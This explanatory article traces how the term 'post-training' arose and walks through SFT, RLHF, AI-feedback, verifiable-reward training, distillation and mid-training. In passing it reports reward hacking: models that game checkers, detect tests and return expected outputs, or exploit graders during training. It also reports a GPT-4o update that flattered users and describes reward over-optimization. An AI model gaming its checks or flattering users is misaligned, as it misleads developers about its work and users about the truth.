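# Post-training: how language models are shaped after pretraining, and where the term came from

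## What the word means and where it came from

Post-training is the training that a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. After that first stage, a model continues whatever a user types, in any style that fits. Post-training turns it into the released product, usually an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, and on two kinds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people are likely to prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check. The term spread in this sense in 2023 and 2024. Before then, researchers mostly spoke of fine-tuning, instruction tuning, alignment or adaptation, and some used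 "post-training" for other things.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's open model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits every number into its digits, so "2006" takes up four tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Given a run of tokens, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

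Pretraining sets those probabilities. It needs no human labels, because at every position in a document the right answer is just the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability the model gave to the actual third token after seeing the first two. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

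Pretraining produces a base model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, described base models in a May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said a base model can generate text that looks like a random page from the web and can take on all sorts of personas, or consistent characters. In his account, post-training narrows this behaviour to one persona, a helpful chat assistant, and aims for outputs that people like and find useful rather than imitation of the web.

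In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert shows the effect of post-training by giving two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moved on to John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law, what looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and some facts about the 2009 calendar. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

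Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, applied post-training to that same base model, so both answers come from models with the same original pretraining. Both have the right name in the first three words. The base model has no tendency to treat the sentence as a question and stop once it has answered, and there is no reason it should, since documents on the web seldom end after a president's name. A single prompt can't establish how often base models ramble like this, and because Tülu 3 went through several methods in turn, the example doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The behaviour is familiar, though. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual ways base models fall short as assistants: they repeat the question, invent further questions, add related context, or answer in a form that people don't much like.

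Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, usually on far less data and for a particular purpose. In this broad sense, SFT, RLHF and RLVR are all fine-tuning.

### Why the first stage is only "pre"

The prefix in "pretraining" puzzles many newcomers, since pretraining uses the most data and looks like the main stage of training. It made more sense in 2018, when Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder presented ULMFiT, OpenAI presented the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, and Google presented BERT in a paper that also had "Pre-training" in its title. All three trained a model on plain text to prepare it for other tasks.

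The intended task might be filtering spam or sorting film reviews into favourable and hostile ones. Labelled examples for such a task were scarce, but unlabelled text was plentiful, so researchers first trained a model on the unlabelled text. They then replaced or extended its last layer so that it output a label instead of a token, and fine-tuned the model on the few labelled examples they had. The earlier training was called "pretraining" because it prepared the model for fine-tuning, which taught it the task.

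*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that much early research aimed at models for transfer to later tasks, until OpenAI's GPT-3 performed impressively without fine-tuning. The later task was now optional, so people could reasonably have gone back to saying "training", but the prefix "pre-" stuck (the P in GPT stands for "pre-trained"). When companies began to turn base models into general assistants, "pretraining" was the established name for the first stage, but they had not agreed on a name for the second.

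### Other things that went by the name

"Post-training" was already in use, and one of its meanings came directly from the BERT recipe. In *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted BERT to answer shoppers' questions from product reviews, but BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, which contains hardly any opinions. The team had few labelled examples and too little computing power to pretrain a new model on reviews from scratch.

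They added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning and named it post-training. Part of it repeated BERT's pretraining exercises, such as guessing a hidden word, on review text. BERT may learn from Wikipedia to complete "The ___ is bright" with "sun", but in a laptop review the missing word could well be "screen". The other part used a general reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 examples to give the model practice at finding answers in a passage. Fine-tuning on the reviews themselves came last. This early form of post-training has more in common with what developers now call mid-training than with the training that turns a model into an assistant.

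Engineers who compress neural networks use "post-training" in nearly the opposite sense, as an adjective meaning "after training is over". Quantization stores each of a network's numbers with fewer binary digits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. More training can recover part of the loss, but *post-training quantization* does without it. *Post-training 4-bit quantization of convolution networks for rapid-deployment* (2018) defines it as shrinking the finished model with no retraining or fine-tuning, so the model learns nothing new. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) did this to language models with 175 billion parameters, cutting each parameter to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours of GPU time with negligible loss of accuracy.

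A third sense comes from people who forecast and govern AI. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wrote of "post-training enhancements", by which they meant any technique that improves a model after its initial development. They sorted these into five types:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator;
- prompting, such as asking the model to think step by step;
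- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the work of several copies of a model;
- methods for choosing among many candidate solutions;
- better data for fine-tuning.

Some of these involve training. Others, like putting a few solved examples into the prompt, leave every parameter as it was.

To compare such different enhancements, Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C scores higher with an enhancement, they estimate the computation C′ that a model without it would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. These estimates are rough because the team ran no experiments and relied on results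 from other people's papers, and they report little confidence in any individual estimate.

One row in their table is InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard pattern for RLHF. They estimate that it took about 0.31 percent of training compute. Its gain was over 3,900 at following instructions and over 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many more. This third sense therefore overlaps with the current one, because it includes the training that makes assistants, but it also includes much that isn't training.

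### Two meanings of "alignment tuning"

The work that produced InstructGPT and ChatGPT meanwhile went by other names. Of these, "alignment tuning" is the most likely to mislead a reader today, because writers in 2023 used it to mean different things. In December, Lin and colleagues used it for SFT and RLHF together, explaining in a footnote that they did so for simplicity. In the first version of their overview, in July, Naveed and colleagues listed "Alignment Tuning" separately, after "Instruction Finetuning", and meant only the use of human feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

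Lin and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. Two of the tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had been through SFT but not RLHF. Under the narrower definition, neither had received any alignment tuning, and a finding about "alignment tuning" from this paper would be about something else.

Some developers dropped "tuning" and spoke of alignment. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) titled the chapter after the one on pretraining "Alignment" and described their model as "further aligned" by SFT and RLHF. Their stated purpose was a model that follows instructions and fits human values. But they also prepared long documents for both steps to make the model better at handling long texts, a useful skill that fits the word "alignment" only loosely.

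### How "post-training" took over

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) uses the word in its abstract, which credits a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better behaved. Here the word is an adjective modifying "alignment". The report also refers to "RLHF post-training" and "post-training data", and one figure caption uses "the post-training" as a noun. People at OpenAI were evidently already comfortable with the term. Nothing in the report suggests it was new to them, so it would be a mistake to treat this as the first appearance of the modern sense.

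The credits at the end of the report follow an older division of labour. Most of the people who did this work are listed under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", which has 23 core contributors and names Schulman as overall lead. That heading covers the reward model (the model that scores responses during RLHF), refusals, model safety and the earlier InstructGPT research. The term "post-training" appears in the vision section, in the subheading "Deployment & post-training", which lists seven people.

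According to a later biography published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, however, Schulman co-led "the post-training team" at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. The biography dates from after Schulman's move to Anthropic, so it is evidence of who led the group but poor evidence of what the group was called in 2022. Patel introduced Schulman as the leader of OpenAI's post-training team in May 2024, so the name was in use by then, but it is unclear when the team adopted it. People readily apply the term to work done before it was in use. In January 2025, Schulman and Barret Zoph, listed in the GPT-4 credits as overall training lead, told the history of ChatGPT from its first prototypes in a Stanford HAI seminar titled *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025).

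Meta's reports on two generations of Llama make a cleaner comparison, since the same company published them a year apart. In July 2023, Touvron and colleagues described their work on the chat model under the heading "Fine-tuning", called it "alignment techniques, including both instruction tuning and RLHF", and released "pretrained and fine-tuned" models. In July 2024, Meta released "pre-trained and post-trained" models, presented pre-training and post-training as the two stages of development, and defined post-training in a footnote as "any model training that happens outside of pre-training".

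The Allen Institute for AI used three different terms in about a year and a half in the subtitles of its papers on the Tülu models, which are named after a hybrid camel. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (June 2023) has "Instruction Tuning" in its subtitle, and *Camels in a Changing Climate* (November 2023) has "LM Adaptation". The Tülu 3 paper, published a year later, is subtitled "Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training". In it, Lambert and colleagues defined post-training as a collection of techniques that includes instruction tuning, RLHF "and other types of finetuning", and they also applied the term to InstructGPT and Tülu 2.

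"Post-training" describes only when the work happens, whereas "RLHF" names a method and "alignment" an aim. By 2024 the broader term was useful to developers because they were working on a wide range of skills at this stage. Meta used it to teach Llama 3 to operate tools, and saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues set out to improve core skills that included knowledge recall, mathematics and code, as well as chat and safety.

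Judging by the Llama reports, the change in name more likely came from the widening list of purposes than from new algorithms. Llama 2 had used SFT followed by RLHF, including a full reinforcement learning algorithm. For Llama 3, Meta used the broader name but deliberately chose a simpler procedure, avoiding such algorithms because it considered them less stable and harder to scale.

RLVR came too late to have started the trend. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in the Tülu 3 paper, four months after the Llama 3 report and twenty months after the GPT-4 report. But RLVR did make it awkward to return to the older labels. "Human feedback" is the wrong description for a program that checks whether a sum is correct, because the check doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Lambert recalls that RLHF drew much of the field's interest in early 2023, and now calls it "just one piece of post-training",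 next to instruction tuning and RLVR.

By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. Davidson and colleagues had estimated a third of 1 percent for InstructGPT.

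## The training methods, step by step

A base model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" may well continue with "What is 18 × 25?", because a line like that on the web often comes from a worksheet. Post-training should make it answer 408. Depending on the method, the model learns from an example to copy, a person's choice between two responses, an AI's choice between them, or a program's check of the result.

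### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT starts with someone writing a response to a prompt, such as "17 × 24 = 408". Software then places the prompt and response in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and where the assistant's turn begins and ends. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the response tokens count, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*.

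loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the response. A tokenizer like Llama 2's splits 408 into three tokens. If the model gives "4", "0" and "8" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, they add −log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.02, to the loss. Training raises these probabilities. The prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them.

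SFT teaches format quickly because every example demonstrates it. A thousand examples on a thousand subjects all train the model to answer and then stop, whereas a given fact may appear in only one of them. Lambert estimates that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain, and about a million prompts for a general model. The examples have become much longer. The SFT data for Tülu 3 contained about 300 million tokens, and the data for Olmo 3, a reasoning model released about a year later, contained about 20 billion.

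Other models now write most of these examples. For a model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had another model, Kimi K3, write solutions to mathematics and science problems, and discarded any reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens.

The weakness of SFT is that the loss measures only how well the model matches the example. It doesn't reward a model for being likely to write "340 + 68 = 408" if the example is worded differently, and if the example contains the wrong answer 418, training teaches the model to write 418. SFT also suffers from *exposure bias*. During training the model always continues from the example's text, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes, and SFT gives it little practice at recovering from them.

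In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well a general model can learn by imitating specialists. They used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of three domains, then fine-tuned a general model on the specialists' responses. The general model matched the specialist at following instructions, but closed only 65 percent of the gap in software engineering.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

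In RLHF, the model writes its own responses, and each response gets a score as a whole. The model learns what to avoid from responses that score low, which it can't learn by copying examples.

The scores come from a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For the multiplication prompt, a pair might be "408" with the working shown and "408" alone. The team then removed a language model's last layer and trained the model to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

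A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the response with working scores 2.0 and the bare answer scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82 percent chance that a person prefers the response with working. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made. It is 0.20 if they chose the response with working and 1.70 if they chose the bare answer, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more.

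Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82 percent, so a score of 2.0 does not by itself show whether a response is correct. The comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm makes its tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. The objective, as Lambert gives it, is to maximize

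E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over the prompts and the responses that π, the model in training, gives to them. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning (usually the SFT model). The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over π's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely produce.

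The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.61. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.16 from that response's reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started but limits how far it can change to increase its reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and pushing its score too high makes responses worse, a problem called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have been expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimized a language model against the proxies. The proxy scores kept climbing, while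 the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, adds that with larger proxies the fall came later and was gentler. Since the gold model also only approximates people's judgement, the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak lies with real people.

For the multiplication prompt, an over-optimized model might write three confident, well-formatted paragraphs that end in the wrong answer, 418. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer long, confident answers, the reward model may score those paragraphs above a bare "408". The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in that direction, but it doesn't correct the scores.

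A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to validate nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, a reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

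Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO for Tülu 3, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and had slightly better average scores.

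### AI feedback in place of human comparisons

RLAIF works like RLHF, except that a language model compares the responses instead of people. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) established the method. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own responses. The revised responses became training examples for SFT. Next, a model received a prompt, two responses and one of the principles, and chose the response that better fitted the principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Anthropic used AI judgements for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

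A principle for the multiplication prompt could be "Choose the response that is correct and whose working a reader can follow". The judge would then pick the response that shows its working over the one that gives only "408". To change the standard, developers rewrite the principle and run the judge again, without hiring people to make new comparisons.

DeepSeek did something close to this for tasks that are hard to check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced conventional reward models on these tasks with a *generative* reward model, a language model that evaluates responses by generating text. It applies rubrics, which are lists of criteria that DeepSeek wrote. The judge is the same network as the model in training, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says it needed only a minimal set of human annotations. It doesn't call the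 method RLAIF, but the term fits because an AI guided by written criteria does the judging.

NVIDIA uses the name RLHF for a similar method. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, a generative reward model compared each response with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averaged its scores across several rubrics. NVIDIA also added newly collected preference data, so the older name isn't wrong, but readers can no longer tell from it how much of the judging people did.

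An AI judge passes on its own mistakes. If a network miscalculates 17 × 24 as 418, it may give full marks to a response that says 418, and training will then reinforce the error. DeepSeek says that using the same network to answer and to judge makes scoring very robust, but a judge that shares all its parameters with the model it grades is also especially likely to miss that model's mistakes.

### Rewards from a checker

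In RLVR, a program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the known answer, here 408. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Half of their 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs.

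Reinforcement learning needs some idea of how well the model should be expected to do, so that it can tell a good response from a lucky prompt. PPO, which the Tülu team used, trains a second network to estimate this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's recent reports, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each response gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

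advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token in the two correct responses more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. If six of the eight had been correct, the advantages would have been about +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude.

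If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. A strong model today would get 17 × 24 right every time, so this prompt would waste computing power. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only sometimes. NVIDIA measured how hard its tasks were for the current model before training on them, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

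When a checker tests only the final number, a response that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out gets full reward, and the update makes both errors more likely. The checker also can't measure whether an explanation is clear, and it can't score a condolence letter, which has no correct answer to compare against.

Developers add rules to cover some of this. When NVIDIA trained a model to reason about video, it gave no reward to correct answers whose reasoning section was malformed, and reduced the reward by up to 5 percent for long reasoning. The checker is sometimes another language model rather than a simple program. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to verify answers in mathematics and science, which brings back some of the risks of an AI judge.

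A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. If the checker only searched the response for "408", a model could pass by listing every number from 1 to 1,000. Code can pass its tests without solving the problem if it detects them and returns the expected outputs. Lambert says models now exploit graders and test software in similar ways during large-scale training.

Even a real improvement on one test can come with worse results on others. Some training runs of the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 89.4 percent on a test of grade-school mathematics but tended to do worse on other tests. The released version scored 87.6 percent on the math test.

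### How developers combine the methods

InstructGPT's training had three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning with PPO on 31,000 prompts. The last step made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to reduce the decline.

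Tülu 3 (2024) used far more examples and added RLVR at the end. Its SFT stage had 939,344 prompts, its preference stage applied DPO to 354,192 comparisons, and RLVR used the 29,946 checkable prompts. Because Lambert and colleagues published scores after each stage, it is possible to see roughly what each one did to the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
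| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference training brought the largest gains after SFT, even in mathematics. Safety scores fell during both preference training and RLVR. The mathematics results were different for the 405-billion-parameter model, where DPO lowered the competition mathematics score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

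DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made RLVR the main part of post-training. In Lambert's account, DeepSeek began with SFT on filtered reasoning examples from an earlier model, R1-Zero, then ran RLVR until the scores levelled off. It sampled many responses from the resulting model and kept the good ones, a technique called rejection sampling. This produced about 800,000 examples for a second round of SFT, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkers with reward models for general preferences.

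The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a see-saw effect when one model is trained on everything, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To avoid this, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each domain, then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the single model learns from text it has written itself.

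Ma and colleagues set out the steps. Developers first give the base model general SFT, then make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning in its own domain. These copies become the teachers. The student starts from the same SFT model and responds to prompts from all the domains, and the teacher for that domain calculates how probable it would have found each token in the student's response. In one version of the method, each token gets its own advantage:

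advantage of a token = log p_teacher − log p_student

Suppose the student has written "17 × 24 = 4" and continues with "1", on its way to 418 instead of 408. If the student gave "1" a probability of 0.30 and the mathematics teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.4, and the update makes that token much less likely. A checker would mark the whole response wrong without locating the mistake. Because the student wrote the text, it also gets feedback on its own errors, which SFT on a teacher's responses can't provide.

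In the three-domain experiment, Ma and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is the SFT model's level and 1 is the specialists' level. Distillation reached 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all the domains at once reached 0.88, SFT on the specialists' responses 0.82, training on one domain after another 0.78, and averaging the specialists' parameters 0.33. Distillation also needed far fewer examples, though that comparison excludes the teachers' own training. Mixed reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than distillation on one of the two mathematics tests.

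The recipe spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, with separate specialists for human preference, safety and abstention, and for subjects like mathematics and code.

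Nemotron 3.5 Super has an "alignment teacher" of this kind, trained mainly with RLHF to be good at chat and well calibrated to human preferences. Its student had already been through SFT and a joint round of RLVR and RLHF. NVIDIA then distilled the teachers into the student in two stages, because some test scores peaked within a few steps and declined with further training. The alignment teacher handled 20 percent of the prompts in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. The reasoning teacher handled 25 percent in the first stage and none in the second, when a frozen copy of the student helped preserve what the student had learned.

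Developers haven't settled on this recipe, and Lambert notes that their methods still vary widely. NVIDIA itself trained the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with only SFT and RLVR, without specialist teachers.

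## Mid-training and where post-training begins

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and SFT. The model keeps learning to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more selective mix of text. Researchers disagree about whether this stage belongs to pretraining, to post-training or to neither, so two people can give different figures for how much post-training the same model had.

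### A word with several early meanings

OpenAI used the term "mid-training" in April 2024, in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*. It had built a custom model with Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Existing models reasoned well but didn't know enough case law. After trying prompting, document retrieval and fine-tuning, Harvey worked with OpenAI to add the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. OpenAI said it had changed every step of training, "from domain-specific mid-training to customizing post-training processes". Factual responses rose by 83 percent, and attorneys preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. OpenAI didn't report the effect of mid-training separately.

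It didn't define the term either. A reader quoted the passage on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Blog post of April2024*, and asked "What is mid-training?" Someone replied that it probably wasn't the kind of fine-tuning ordinary customers could buy, and hoped OpenAI would explain.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that other developers used "mid-training" for other things. Microsoft used it for a phase in training Phi-3.5 that added multilingual text and long documents. The developers of the Chinese model Yi-Lightning used it for a transition in which they gradually changed the mix of data. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI used it to mean lowering the learning rate while switching to better data.

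*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OLMo 2 team trained its 7-billion-parameter model. The team first trained it on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They ran the second stage three times from the same starting point, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the three resulting models.

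Developers used mid-training before the term existed. Meta trained Llama 3 on long documents for 800 billion tokens, then ran a short final phase in which it favoured its best sources, and it counted both phases as pretraining. Mo and colleagues include both phases in their survey of mid-training.

### How the stage works

Each training step changes a model's parameters by this rule:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

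The gradient measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a parameter is 0.5 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 0.498, and a rate of 0.0001 moves it to 0.4998. Training software estimates the gradient from a small batch of text, so every step is somewhat noisy. Large steps make fast progress early on but keep overshooting later, so developers usually lower the rate towards the end, which they call annealing.

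Mid-training usually combines this falling rate with a change of data. Mo and colleagues explain that by then a model has seen trillions of tokens from the web and gains little from more noisy text. Developers give more weight to mathematics, code, science and textbook-style material, some of it written by other models. They also add longer documents to teach the model to use more than the 4,000 to 8,000 tokens it could handle at first. A small share of the mix may be questions with answers or instructions with responses. Tu and colleagues report that making instruction data about 1 percent of the examples can greatly reduce the SFT a model needs later.

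A model trained only on mathematics tends to get worse at other things, so developers keep general text in the mix. When Meta tried new datasets on Llama 3, it gave them 30 percent of the weight and kept its usual mix for the other 70. Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training, which keeps this general text, from *continued pretraining*, in which developers train a finished model on specialist text without trying to preserve the original mix. Developers don't apply the distinction consistently. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, calls part of its training "continued pretraining", while researchers at NVIDIA list the same work as mid-training.

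The learning rate doesn't always fall, either. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe for preparing models to work as software agents. The recipe starts from a finished base model, raises its learning rate and then holds it constant. In one test, a rate of 0.00001 lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 79.7 to 78.8. A rate of 0.00005 lowered it to 61.7, even though the training data still included old pretraining text. The recipe still uses the higher rate for the smaller model, because it brought larger gains on agent tasks.

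### What mid-training does for reinforcement learning

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training on seven open base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, from the Granite, LLaMA, Mistral and Nemotron-H families. They trained each model on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. Depending on the model, the average score rose by 17 to 41 points on three mathematics tests and by 6 to 11 points on two programming tests. Mistral-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 1.7 to 70.7 percent.

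The abstract says general performance was preserved, which is true of most of the averages but not of every model. Mistral-Small, the largest, lost more than 5 points on one of the two general test suites. Training on texts of at most 8,192 tokens also made the models worse at handling longer ones. With 128,000 tokens of input, Granite-3.3's score on a retrieval test fell from 59.1 to 6.5. The team raised it to 42.2 by blending in some of the base model's parameters and training on long texts.

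Next, the team ran reinforcement learning on the mid-trained models. The table gives the average of the mathematics, code and science scores for three of them, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After mid-training and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 11.19 | 29.48 | 41.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.20 | 25.05 | 35.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 7.49 | 21.07 | 29.69 |

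The team also tried reinforcement learning on four base models that had skipped mid-training. Granite-3.3 finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 lower in code and 5 lower in science than with both mid-training and reinforcement learning. Three of the four models stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The fourth, Nemotron-H, made moderate progress, and Runwal and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining included more mathematics.

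The choice of problems probably exaggerates this gap. For mathematics, the team kept only problems that the mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would solve far fewer of them and would learn nothing from the ones it never solved. Easier problems might have let the base models improve more.

The experiments on science data are more convincing because the team changed one thing at a time. With only mathematics and code in both stages, Granite-3.3 scored 35.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions. Adding science data to the reinforcement learning raised the score to 35.7, while adding it to mid-training instead raised it to 52.9. For this model, at least, how much science ability reinforcement learning could bring out depended on mid-training.

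Mid-training also changes the model far more than reinforcement learning does. In Granite-3.3, mid-training altered about 91 percent of the parameters by more than 1 percent, while reinforcement learning altered about 4 percent of them that much. The overall change from mid-training was some 580 times larger. When Runwal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, the change was about as small, but the results were much worse. They say the causal mechanism has yet to be established.

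Reinforcement learning can succeed without worked reasoning in mid-training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with about a trillion parameters whose mid-training emphasised science, mathematics and code. Its training included no reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions written by other models) before reinforcement learning, yet it scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025. The models in PRISM were far smaller and may have needed more preparation.

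### Where to draw the line

Tu and colleagues distinguish the two stages by their objectives, with mid-training keeping next-token prediction and post-training adopting the specialised objectives of SFT and reinforcement learning. But SFT also uses next-token prediction, usually with the loss limited to the response, and NVIDIA limits the loss in mid-training too. When it trains models on records of AI agents at work, it computes the loss only on the agents' own turns, not on the output of their tools. Including that output lowered a later score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by about 10 points. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, calls mid-training and SFT "almost indistinguishable in some ways", since both introduce models to reasoning.

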